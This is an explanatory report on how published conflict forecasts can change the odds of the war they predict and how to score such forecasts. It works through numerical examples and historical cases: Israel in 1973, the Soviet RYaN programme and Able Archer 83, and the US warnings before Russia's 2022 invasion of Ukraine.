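# Conflict forecasts that change the odds of conflict, and how to score them

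## How a published forecast can change what it predicts

A conflict forecast is an estimate of how likely a war, invasion or armed attack is within a stated period, usually given as a probability. Intelligence agencies, research institutes and AI systems produce these forecasts. So do prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and observers read the price as a probability. Unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the rain, a conflict forecast can reach the ministers, generals, soldiers and bankers whose decisions the war depends on, and some of them may decide differently after reading it. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. The investor George Soros uses the word "reflexivity" for cases where a situation and people's beliefs about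 it influence each other. Machine learning researchers study predictions that affect their own outcomes under the name "performative prediction".

Suppose a country has moved forty thousand troops to the border of a smaller neighbour, and a research institute with a long and good record on such crises is deciding whether to publish a probability of invasion. A high figure may lead the neighbour to call up reserves and mine the roads until an invasion looks too risky to try. But the other country's generals may see the call-up as preparation for an attack and decide to invade before it is finished. Even if the institute's analysts understand the situation perfectly when they publish, their forecast can be wrong because publishing it changes what happens next.

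The no-publication probability is the chance of invasion if the institute never publishes its forecast. The response function, f(p), is the chance of invasion once the institute has published a forecast of p. A forecast is correct if it equals the chance of invasion after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty for forecasters. The paper's reason is that if f(p) can be far from p, a reader who sees 30% on the website learns very little, since the real risk might be 5% or 80%.

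### Two crises with the same correct forecast

We assume for now that publishing no forecast has the same effect as publishing 0%, so the probability of conflict without a published forecast is f(0). In the defence example, warnings prompt the neighbour to defend itself, and f(p) = 0.60 − 0.5p, so each ten-point increase in the forecast lowers the risk by five points. In the mobilisation example, warnings prompt both armies to mobilise, and f(p) = 0.20 + 0.5p, so each ten-point increase raises the risk by five points.

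| The institute publishes | Risk of invasion, defence example | Risk of invasion, mobilisation example |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (same as 0%) | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% |

The correct forecast is 40% in both examples. Silence would have left the risk at 60% in one and 20% in the other.

An institute that ignores its own influence will publish the wrong risk in both examples. In the defence example, its analysts' private estimate is 60%, and publishing it lowers the risk to 30%. In the mobilisation example, their private estimate is 20%, and publishing it raises the risk to 30%. If they keep correcting the defence forecast by publishing the risk that their last number produced, their forecasts go from 60% to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, alternating above and below 40% as they approach it.

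In the defence example, accuracy also conflicts with safety. If the institute posts 40%, its forecast is accurate and the risk is 40%. If it posts 100%, its forecast is badly wrong, but the risk falls to 10%. The blog essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes climate scientists facing the same conflict. They worry that a forecast that accounts for society's response will reduce the concern that drives the response. But Rochberg (1967) points out in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a RAND Corporation paper, that forecasters who become known for inaccuracy lose influence over readers, and that people tend to discount predictions obviously made for effect. The institute could post 100% once or twice before its forecasts stopped affecting the risk.

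The two most common ways to score forecasts are the Brier score and calibration. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if war comes and 0.16 if it does not, which averages 0.24 when war follows four times in ten. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided they cannot affect the event. That condition fails here because publishing a forecast can change the odds of conflict.

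If the institute publishes a forecast of 40% in each of a hundred crises and forty wars follow, its calibration is perfect and its average Brier score is 0.24, whichever example is true. Yet it has prevented twenty wars in the defence example and caused twenty in the mobilisation example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) makes the general point that a forecaster can influence events so that outcomes look as if they were drawn at random from the forecast probabilities. An onlooker would then conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was simply very good at forecasting.

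### From the self-fulfilling prophecy to the fixed point

The sociologist Robert Merton worried about this kind of vindication. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank, sound in 1932, whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent, queue for their money and so make it insolvent. The prophet can then point to the ruined bank as proof. Merton applied the same pattern to war. Officials on both sides come to believe that war between their countries is "inevitable". They grow apart, answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and pile up arms until "the anticipation of war helps create the actuality". Merton's definition requires the prophecy to be false at the start. The mobilisation example fits if the institute's 40% is compared with the 20% it would have been had the institute published nothing. Merton mentioned the opposite case, the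 "suicidal prophecy" that prevents its own fulfilment, only in a footnote.

A year later, the political scientist Harold Lasswell (1949) took up the point about war in *"Inevitable" War*. He argued that believing a third world war was inevitable might well help to bring one on. He added, also in a footnote, that assertions of inevitable peace can lead to war too, because they invite aggression. The footnote fits the defence example in the middle column of the table, where warnings prompt defence and a reassuring forecast is therefore dangerous.

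Neither writer asked whether a forecaster who knew all this could still get the number right, a question economists had been asking for some time. Perdomo traces their doubts to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, which held that accurate public forecasts of the economy are in general impossible because they can negate themselves. The argument is that when the forecaster allows for the public's reaction and publishes a new number, the public reacts to that number too, and so on without end.

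Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can still be correct when people respond to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, analyzed a commodity market in which suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Herbert Simon analyzed elections in which voters respond to published polls. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, but for a single probability the argument can be shown on a square graph. The horizontal axis is the probability the institute publishes, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the risk that results. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of the response function starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal, since risk can't be less than zero, and ends on the right edge at or below it, since risk can't be more than 100%. If the curve has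 no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast is correct at that point. The theorem extends this to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

The argument holds even if repeated corrections never converge, although the philosopher Roger Buck supposed in the 1960s that they had to. Suppose that publishing a forecast of p produces a risk of f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who publishes 80% produces a risk of 20%. Correcting the forecast to 20% produces a risk of 80%, and further corrections alternate between the two forever. A forecast of 50% is still correct, because publishing it produces a risk of 50%.

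There can also be more than one correct forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one if reactions are damped, meaning that a change in the forecast always moves the risk by at most some fixed fraction of that change. Both 40% examples are damped, with a fraction of one half. Without damping there may be several, as in their example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. They choose a response function for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct forecasts. Publishing 50% would produce a risk of about 48%, and repeated updates would move the forecast towards 10%. Publishing 70% would produce a risk of about 72%, and updates would move the forecast towards 90%. An editor who picks one of the three correct forecasts is therefore choosing how likely the run will be.

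### What the critics objected to

In a conclusion that Rochberg quotes, Grunberg and Modigliani wrote that their result makes correct public prediction possible only if correct private prediction is possible, and that the main difficulties of social forecasting are therefore those of private prediction. In this report's terms, the main difficulty for an institute is working out the no-publication probability.

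Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster has to know the entire response function to find the correct public forecast. That includes how far people will believe the forecast, and the correct forecast changes with the degree of belief. If the institute's warnings in the defence example produce only half as much reaction, the response function becomes 0.60 − 0.25p and the correct forecast moves from 40% to 48%. The institute may therefore never find the correct number, even if one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, went further and questioned whether one exists. In Jordan's model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

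Karl Egil Aubert, a Norwegian algebraist, objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables and that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about society, or even about what is possible in it. He also called the proof redundant, since everyone already knew from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true. These objections were part of a wider complaint. In a 1984 essay, Aubert remarked that in many academic quarters the best way to impress or silence a colleague is to cite a deep theorem. The essay's introduction appears in *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, a page in MacTutor, the University of St Andrews history-of-mathematics archive. John Barrow, of the University of Sussex, repeated the objection to continuous variables in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like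 choices".

Simon replied to Aubert, and returned to the question in 1997 with *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. The objection about discreteness has a good answer, at least for forecasts of war. An invasion either happens or does not, but the published forecast and the response function's output are both probabilities, which can take any value from 0 to 100% however few people make the decisions. Discrete choices are a problem only if they make the response function jump. Aubert's objection to proving facts by mathematics is harder to answer. Grunberg and Modigliani said that their conditions normally hold in the world, but finding out whether a particular cabinet's reaction to a forecast has a jump requires studying that cabinet.

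### When no published number is right

Jumps are plausible in a crisis because governments and international bodies tend to act at thresholds. Suppose that the United Nations sends peacekeepers to the border exactly when the institute's forecast exceeds 50%, that peacekeepers always stop the war, and that the risk without them is 80%. Any forecast up to 50% leaves the risk at 80%, and any higher forecast reduces it to zero. The curve therefore jumps over the diagonal without touching it, and no single published number is right. The example adapts one from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), in which officials impose social distancing only when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works.

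Real thresholds are seldom so sharp. If the members of the Security Council disagree, the chance of a deployment might climb steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to certainty at 55%. The risk of war would then change continuously with the forecast, and a correct forecast would exist again, at about 49%. But as Boeken and colleagues remark, a correct forecast need not lead to a desirable outcome. At 49%, peacekeepers would go into about 39% of such crises and war would break out in nearly half, whereas a false forecast of 55% would prevent every war.

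Perdomo offers another solution, which is to randomise the forecast, and it works even when people react abruptly. Suppose that, with the sharp threshold, the institute publishes 50% in 63 of 100 crises and 51% in the other 37. About fifty wars follow, and the average forecast is just over 50%, so forecasts and outcomes match on average. But war follows 80% of the 50% forecasts and none of the 51% forecasts. Perdomo's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers any finite list of tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, and a test that separates 50% from 51% is not smooth. The method also has to learn from past cases. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases in which people reacted according to the same rule, and a conflict forecaster has few of those.

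A forecaster can also publish a conditional forecast instead of a single number. Here that would be 80% without peacekeepers and zero with them, and this forecast stays right whatever the Council does.

### The readers of a conflict forecast

A forecast changes the risk of war only through people who read it or hear about it, and the same forecast can lead them to act in ways that raise or lower that risk.

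The attacker's leaders learn from a published forecast how much outsiders have noticed. If their plan relied on surprise, they may delay the attack or bring it forward before the defence is ready. If the forecast probability is low, they may conclude that nobody is watching. The target's government can call up reserves, disperse its aircraft and ask for talks. It can also strike first, or play down the warning because it worries more about panic at home than about the predicted attack.

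Ordinary people in the target country may respond to a forecast by leaving, hoarding food, emptying their bank accounts or volunteering for the army, and their choices depend heavily on what they expect their neighbours to do. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. In a group of only trackers, a fully believed public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

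After a forecast of an attack, allies can send weapons and threaten sanctions, so that attacking would do the attacker more harm. But they may also evacuate their embassies, which the attacker may take as a sign that they don't intend to fight. Investors sell the target's currency and insurers raise the price of covering ships and aircraft, so the government has less money just when it needs more, though the attacker's markets may fall as well. Some investors will sell even if they don't believe the forecast. Rochberg describes a similar chain in which a president predicts a fall in the stock market. Some people sell because they believe the prediction, others because they expect the believers to sell, and others because they expect that second group to sell.

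The response function combines all of this, and it is specific to the forecaster, the day and the audience. An unknown blogger who published the same 40% would have an almost flat response function.

### Only one history

Once the institute has published, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not, which is what the no-publication probability describes. Even for what did happen, there is only one outcome, war or no war, from which to judge a probability. Comparing crises with warnings to crises without them does not solve this, because forecasters speak up most when things look worst. The crises with warnings would therefore end in war more often even if the warnings had no effect.

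An audience can read a great deal into silence, which the examples above treated as equivalent to a forecast of 0%. Rochberg imagines a basketball coach whose players expect some show of confidence before a game. The coach says nothing, and the players take the silence as a forecast of heavy defeat. If the institute has commented on every border crisis for ten years and says nothing about this one, its readers may decide that it knows something terrible, or that there is nothing to worry about.

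In principle, an experiment would show which example is right. Suppose the institute tossed a coin before each crisis and published its forecast only on heads. If silence worked like a forecast of 0%, war would follow 60% of the silent crises in the defence example and 20% in the mobilisation example. Ten silent crises would be enough to pick the right example about nine times in ten. But those response functions are very steep. If each point on the forecast moved the risk by a tenth of a point instead of half a point, with the correct forecast still at 40%, the figures to tell apart would be 44% and 36%, and the institute would need about 240 silent crises. Rochberg pointed out in 1967 that the effect matters most for events that are too large, and involve too many people, to reproduce under controlled conditions. For most wars, the evidence has to come from the forecast's readers, by establishing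 who saw it, what they did next, and whether they would have done it anyway.

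## Israel's false alarm of 1973 and the Soviet war-warning programme of the 1980s

Governments make most of their war forecasts in secret, though the United States published its warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 1973 Israeli intelligence officers gave their estimates of an Egyptian attack to a small group of ministers and generals. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, gathered signs of an American nuclear attack for the Soviet leadership. A forecast that reaches only the people who can mobilise an army may change the odds of war as much as a published one. Secret forecasts also leave written records, and the archives opened so far show much about who read these forecasts and what they did.

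### The alert of May 1973

Israel had held Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since the war of 1967, and Egypt wanted it back. In December 1972 Eli Zeira, the new head of Israeli military intelligence, reported open talk of war in Egypt and what looked like preparations for it at the front. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records that Zeira still called an attack "an illogical act" and its probability very low, while conceding that "in our region, logic doesn't always work".

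The estimate rested on a theory. As Hanan Shai, a lecturer in political science, summarises it, Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range warplanes that could hit the Israeli home front, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. In April 1973 Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter jets arrived in Egypt, which seemed to meet the condition. Reports then reached Israel that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army for war, in a redeployment called Blue-White. Zeira disagreed, arguing that the Arabs knew they were not ready. Soon afterwards the Egyptian army stood down.

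Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wrote in his memoirs that Dayan later said such an alert cost ten million dollars. Sadat also wrote that he had never meant to attack in May and that the preparations were a deception. He had a motive to claim such foresight after his surprise attack succeeded five months later. But minutes of the Israeli discussions also suggest that the alert did not deter Egypt. Most of the measures that Dayan and Elazar ordered would have taken effect only in the medium or long run, and the army called up reservists that spring for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. Egypt may have had little to deter it, although it could hardly have known why the reservists were called up. Deterrence seems the less likely explanation for why Egypt did not attack in May, but nobody has ruled it out.

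The Israelis had even less evidence. They would have seen Egyptian troops mass and then go home whether Egypt had cancelled a planned attack because of the Israeli alert or had only been bluffing. The strategist Michael Handel called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy, and forecasting tournaments face it whenever they have to score a warning that was heeded.

Suppose an analyst warns of an attack, and a minister thinks it equally likely that the analyst is good or a scaremonger. If the analyst is good, the chance of attack is 60% if the army does nothing. If the analyst is a scaremonger, it is 5%. The minister orders an alert, which cuts the risk by five-sixths, to 10% in the first case and under 1% in the second. If peace follows, the minister's confidence that the analyst is good should fall only from 50% to 48%, because peace was very likely either way. A minister who forgets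 that the alert reduced the risk will instead compare a 40% chance of peace with a 95% chance, and confidence will drop to 30%. After a second alert followed by peace, it will be 15%, when it should be 45%. The minister will also, with as little justification, shift that trust to a colleague who had called the risk low all along.

### The low estimate in October

Zeira gained trust when insiders praised him for keeping calm in May, when Dayan and Elazar had apparently been wrong. On 5 October 1973, with Egyptian and Syrian forces massed at the front lines, military intelligence circulated a long list of signs that the two countries were ready to attack. Five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria in its research division thought war was certain or highly likely. Ministers and generals did not know this, because they received a single agreed estimate that gave a low probability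 of war.

*Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, an article from the Israeli research institute INSS, credits Elazar with thinking in terms of risk. Although Zeira rated war extremely unlikely, Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the lines. This was far from enough, because he and Dayan both underestimated the danger that the regular army would struggle without more help. The reserves stayed at home because some leaders feared that calling them all up would cause an escalation, as in the mobilisation example, and others believed that the Arab armies were only holding exercises. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* shows that at 08:05 on 6 October the prime minister, Golda Meir, was still discussing with Dayan, Elazar and Zeira how many reservists to call up. The attack came at 13:50.

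Zeira had given much the same low estimate in December, so the May alert did not create it. The alert probably made the estimate harder to overrule. It may also have made the Libyan and Iraqi jets worthless as evidence, because they had arrived and no war had followed.

Elazar's approach suggests how a government can keep acting on warnings after a false alarm. If a surprise attack would do a hundred times as much harm as an alert, and the alert would avert that harm, then an alert is worthwhile whenever the risk of attack is above 1%. At a risk of 2%, no attack would follow forty-nine alerts in fifty even if the alerts deterred nobody, so a general who stops trusting such warnings after one or two false alarms has misunderstood them.

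### A computer model of the chance of attack

The Soviet programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". Much of what outsiders know about its computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House and that the United States declassified in 2015. According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the 1970s after concluding that it could no longer judge the balance between the superpowers without one.

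Analysts fed the model some 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought these factors had decided the Second World War. The model rated the Soviet Union's combined power against a fixed score of 100 for the United States. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

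The model did not directly measure what American leaders intended. It rested on the premise that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger, so a stagnating Soviet economy raised the forecast risk of an American attack whatever Washington was planning. The threshold could also have been dangerous. In a passage with the source blacked out, the review describes a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Under such a rule, a fall from 41 to 39 would have started the nuclear war the model was built to predict. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had made any plans based on the model, and could not tell how far the model influenced the leaders' thinking.

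### Orders that produced their own evidence

The KGB also ran RYaN through its officers abroad. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war, and made military warning the KGB's first priority. Two months later he told the head of the Stasi, the East German security service, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) quotes this remark from the Stasi's files.

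In February 1983, three months after Andropov became Soviet leader, KGB headquarters sent its London station a standing order to uncover NATO's preparations for a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, smuggled the order out of the embassy in a pocket, according to an account on CrimeReads. In it, headquarters estimated that NATO would need seven to ten days between a preliminary decision to attack and the strike. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they found nothing new.

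Miles lists many of the signs they looked for, as given in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), including full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to evacuate their collections. Each might well happen before a nuclear war, but most also happen in peacetime.

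Officers had to report even when they found nothing. This was sensible in principle, because Moscow could have counted quiet fortnights as evidence of peace, but in practice it became routine paperwork. By 1983 none of the London officers who worked on RYaN believed that an attack was close, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected that the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Gordievsky later wrote that stations had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it.

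According to the advisory board, in early 1984 the London station read about a cruise missile exercise in a British newspaper and sent the story to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked strategically important. It also reported a local campaign for blood donors. Reports usually reached Moscow without context or a named source, so headquarters could not easily tell a newspaper story from secret intelligence. In March headquarters praised the station and singled out the blood-donor report as especially interesting. The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried.

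Such a cycle can inflate a forecast quickly. If analysts in Moscow start with a 1% chance that the United States is preparing to attack, and treat each alarming report as twice as likely if it is preparing as if it is not, seven fortnightly reports will raise their forecast to 56%. But if stations would have sent something alarming every fortnight anyway, the reports are not evidence of an attack, and the forecast should still be 1%. Unlike the rumour about Merton's bank, this belief can grow while the danger stays the same, because the forecaster's own orders generate the reports. The danger increases only if leaders act on the inflated forecast.

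KGB officers saw at least part of the problem. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, Markus Wolf (1984), the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, summarised a KGB general's briefing to Stasi officers in Berlin that August. The KGB had set up a new division for RYaN in July and earmarked 300 posts for the programme, with some officers to watch the indicators around the clock. The general warned against being misled by the number of signs, since about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. Stations would now report monthly, or immediately in an emergency, and would receive tasks derived from the list of indicators but not the list itself. The stated reasons were secrecy and avoiding boilerplate. Withholding the list also gave officers less reason to look for particular signs, such as blood drives, because Moscow was counting them.

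The phrase about "clear-headedness" in this note comes from a passage on training the new division's staff. The National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted (2014), reads too much into it by taking it as a hint that officers thought clear-headedness was lacking and inferring that RYaN increased the danger of war. The collection of trivia continued after the change in orders. A monthly report from the KGB (1986) on signs of a surprise nuclear attack includes tighter policing against terrorism in seven countries, among them Austria and Japan.

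### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The KGB's February order had described NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable stage of immediate preparation for an attack, and the exercise rehearsed such consultations. Tension was already high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people. American Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks, and Soviet planners believed they could reach Moscow in about eight minutes.

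The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, although it found it hard to judge how worried they were. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. Its air forces suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, which the board interpreted as a way of keeping aircraft ready for combat. Crews moved nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units by helicopter. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. The board thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike, and that the United States might have unintentionally put its relationship with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

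Miles disputes most of this, using East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records. Miles argues that RYaN could not have sounded an alarm in November 1983 because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions "have yet to be taken", and the KGB settled its final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but on 15 November it discussed only domestic matters. By Miles's account, the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, when an attack hidden inside it would have been most likely. Nobody has found the urgent telegram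 in an archive.

Guillem Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, agrees that RYaN did not become operational until 1984 at the earliest, but says nobody has satisfactorily explained the unusual Soviet military movements during the exercise. Witness accounts do little to settle the matter. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet general, insisted in 1991 that commanders had not considered war imminent, and accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to please the West. The advisory board, however, cites 1984 reporting in which Akhromeyev used the word "imminent".

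Miles is more convincing than the board on whether Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike. The board relied largely on Western records and on Gordievsky, who was in London and could not see what the General Staff was doing. But the reporting cycle was already under way while the computer system was unfinished. Moscow had sent out its orders in February 1983, and officers in London were inflating their reports that year. The board's most detailed examples, the newspaper story and the blood donors, date from March 1984, so they cannot have contributed to any alarm the previous November. Most likely, RYaN gave the KGB an exaggerated forecast, and few people with the power to start a war were acting on it in November 1983.

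If American commanders had answered the Soviet alert with one of their own, the KGB's stations would have had a real mobilisation to report, and the exercise could have gone worse. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet activity and advised against matching it. The board judged that the officers in charge acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid.

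In May and August 1984, American analysts officially stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board mainly criticised them for offering a single answer. It wanted a short list of possible explanations for the Soviet behaviour, such as propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin or real fear, with a rough probability for each and an estimate of the harm if Washington wrongly dismissed it. Even if fear was the least likely explanation, ignoring it could lead the United States into provocative exercises that raised the risk of war. Elazar reasoned similarly in October 1973, when he raised the alert despite an estimate that war was extremely unlikely.

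President Reagan seems to have given more weight than the official estimates did to the possibility that the Soviets were afraid. According to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2013), he reviewed the reported signs of Soviet alarm, concluded that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and wanted to meet the Soviet leaders to find out.

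## The American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22, partly in the hope of preventing a war, the United States published the kind of forecast that Israel and the Soviet Union had kept secret. By mid-October 2021 American agencies had collected intercepted messages, satellite images and reports from human sources that pointed to a Russian invasion of Ukraine on several fronts, including an assault on Kyiv. President Joe Biden told the agencies to declassify parts of this evidence, and officials released it bit by bit until Russian forces attacked on 24 February 2022.

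### Private warnings, then public ones

The fullest chronology so far is in Jones's *Out of the Shadows* (2026), a US Army War College monograph. Jones draws on officials' recollections and on Shaun Walker's February 2026 reconstruction for the *Guardian*.

Biden's first warnings were private. At the G20 summit in Rome at the end of October, he shared some of the intelligence with the British, French, German and Italian leaders, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In early November he sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow. Vladimir Putin was isolating on the Black Sea coast because of Covid-19, so Burns spoke to him by telephone from the Kremlin. Burns set out Biden's concerns about an invasion and described the consequences Russia would face. He came home believing Putin had already decided to attack.

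On 3 December the White House tried making its intelligence public by giving the *Washington Post* a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. These indicated that Russia was planning an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. Jones's chronology places the leak almost twelve weeks before the invasion and four days before Biden warned Putin again in a video call. This contradicts The Intercept's (2022) later description of publication as a last-minute step that Biden took when few other options remained.

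From January, officials also exposed Russian plans to invent an excuse for war. On 14 January the Pentagon announced that Russia had sent operatives to eastern Ukraine for a false-flag operation, in which agents attack their own side and blame the enemy. On 3 February the State Department described a plan for a fake video showing corpses and actors playing mourners. Officials hoped these "prebuttals" would discredit the propaganda before it appeared.

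| Date | Who warned whom | What they said about the likelihood or timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in private | Strong signs of a large-scale invasion |
| 3 November | Mark Milley, the top US general, at a public conference | Invasion not imminent, but the build-up is a concern |
| 3 December | Officials to the *Washington Post* | Offensive planned for early 2022 |
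| 12 January | Burns to Zelensky, in private | Attack on Kyiv from Belarus, with a landing at Hostomel airport |
| 11 February | Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, to the public | Invasion possible "any day now"; Americans should leave |
| Before 16 February | Biden to allies | Attack could come on 16 February |
| 18 February | Biden to the public | "Convinced" that Putin has decided; attack within days, possibly on Kyiv |
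| 22 February | Officials to Ukraine's foreign minister, in private | Full-scale invasion about to start |

No official in Jones's chronology gave a percentage, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the warnings. The dates were easier to check, and some were wrong. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) report in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that officials had also thought an invasion on 20 January likely. When no attack came on a specified date, the administration gave vaguer ranges and then stopped naming dates, and some observers worried that it was crying wolf. Gustafson and colleagues reply that analysts who promise an exact day will always fail, because a leader with troops in position can order the attack a few hours beforehand.

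A probability for the whole winter would have been harder to dismiss after a few quiet days than a single predicted date, which people can treat as refuted after one uneventful morning. Suppose a forecaster had announced in early December that there was an 80% chance of invasion, spread evenly over the next ten weeks. One quiet week should have lowered the forecast only to 78%, and five quiet weeks to 67%.

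### Allies who remembered Iraq

In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, went to Brussels to brief the ambassadors of NATO's thirty members. French and German officials objected that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the troops it had in place. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff, and some worried that a strong NATO response might provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent, as in the mobilisation example. Walker found that when Haines met NATO's intelligence chiefs, some of them dismissed the idea of an invasion outright. LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), a Lithuanian summary of an earlier reconstruction in the *Washington Post*, reports that only Britain and the Baltic states believed the warnings. Jones adds Canada.

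The doubters had good reason to distrust American intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States had wrongly insisted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A *Washington Post* passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) describes how Paris and Berlin remembered those claims, and how some officials also remembered that Washington had just overestimated how long the Afghan government would last. American agencies withheld much of their raw intelligence to protect their sources, so allies could not check the evidence themselves. Allies could see the troops in commercial satellite images, but they could not tell from the images what Putin intended to do with them.

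French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It was right about the cost. Gustafson and colleagues call its mistake mirror imaging, meaning that the analysts assumed Putin would weigh the cost as they did. In Germany, Bruno Kahl, the head of the foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. A senior American official told The Intercept that the CIA was saying the same thing through January, though people have since treated Kahl's statement as a German failure. Kahl reportedly made a much worse judgement just before the invasion, when he told Burns that it would not happen. He was in Ukraine for talks when it began.

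After a month of briefings, the allies still disagreed about how likely an invasion was, but they agreed to start planning for one. Sullivan later described a deal in which the United States would take diplomacy seriously if the Europeans took the planning seriously. The doubters could agree to this without accepting the American forecast, as long as they thought that an invasion was possible and that being unprepared would be far worse than wasting some time. Elazar reasoned the same way in October 1973.

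The planning helped several governments agree within days of the invasion to impose financial and trade sanctions and freeze Russian assets. Stars and Stripes (2022), the US military newspaper, reported on the day of the attack that such measures would normally have taken months to negotiate. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser noted that Germany and other countries that depended heavily on Russian gas joined in. In London, the intelligence strengthened the case of officials who wanted to send Ukraine anti-tank missiles, and Gustafson and colleagues judge that these weapons were key.

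It is hard to say how much of this the published warnings achieved, because the same governments were getting fuller warnings in private. Publication probably had the most effect on their voters. Gurantz (2024), in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, argues that publication, American military restraint and a willingness to negotiate together helped deny Russia an excuse for the war. This made it easier for governments to support Ukraine, though Gurantz admits the effect is difficult to measure.

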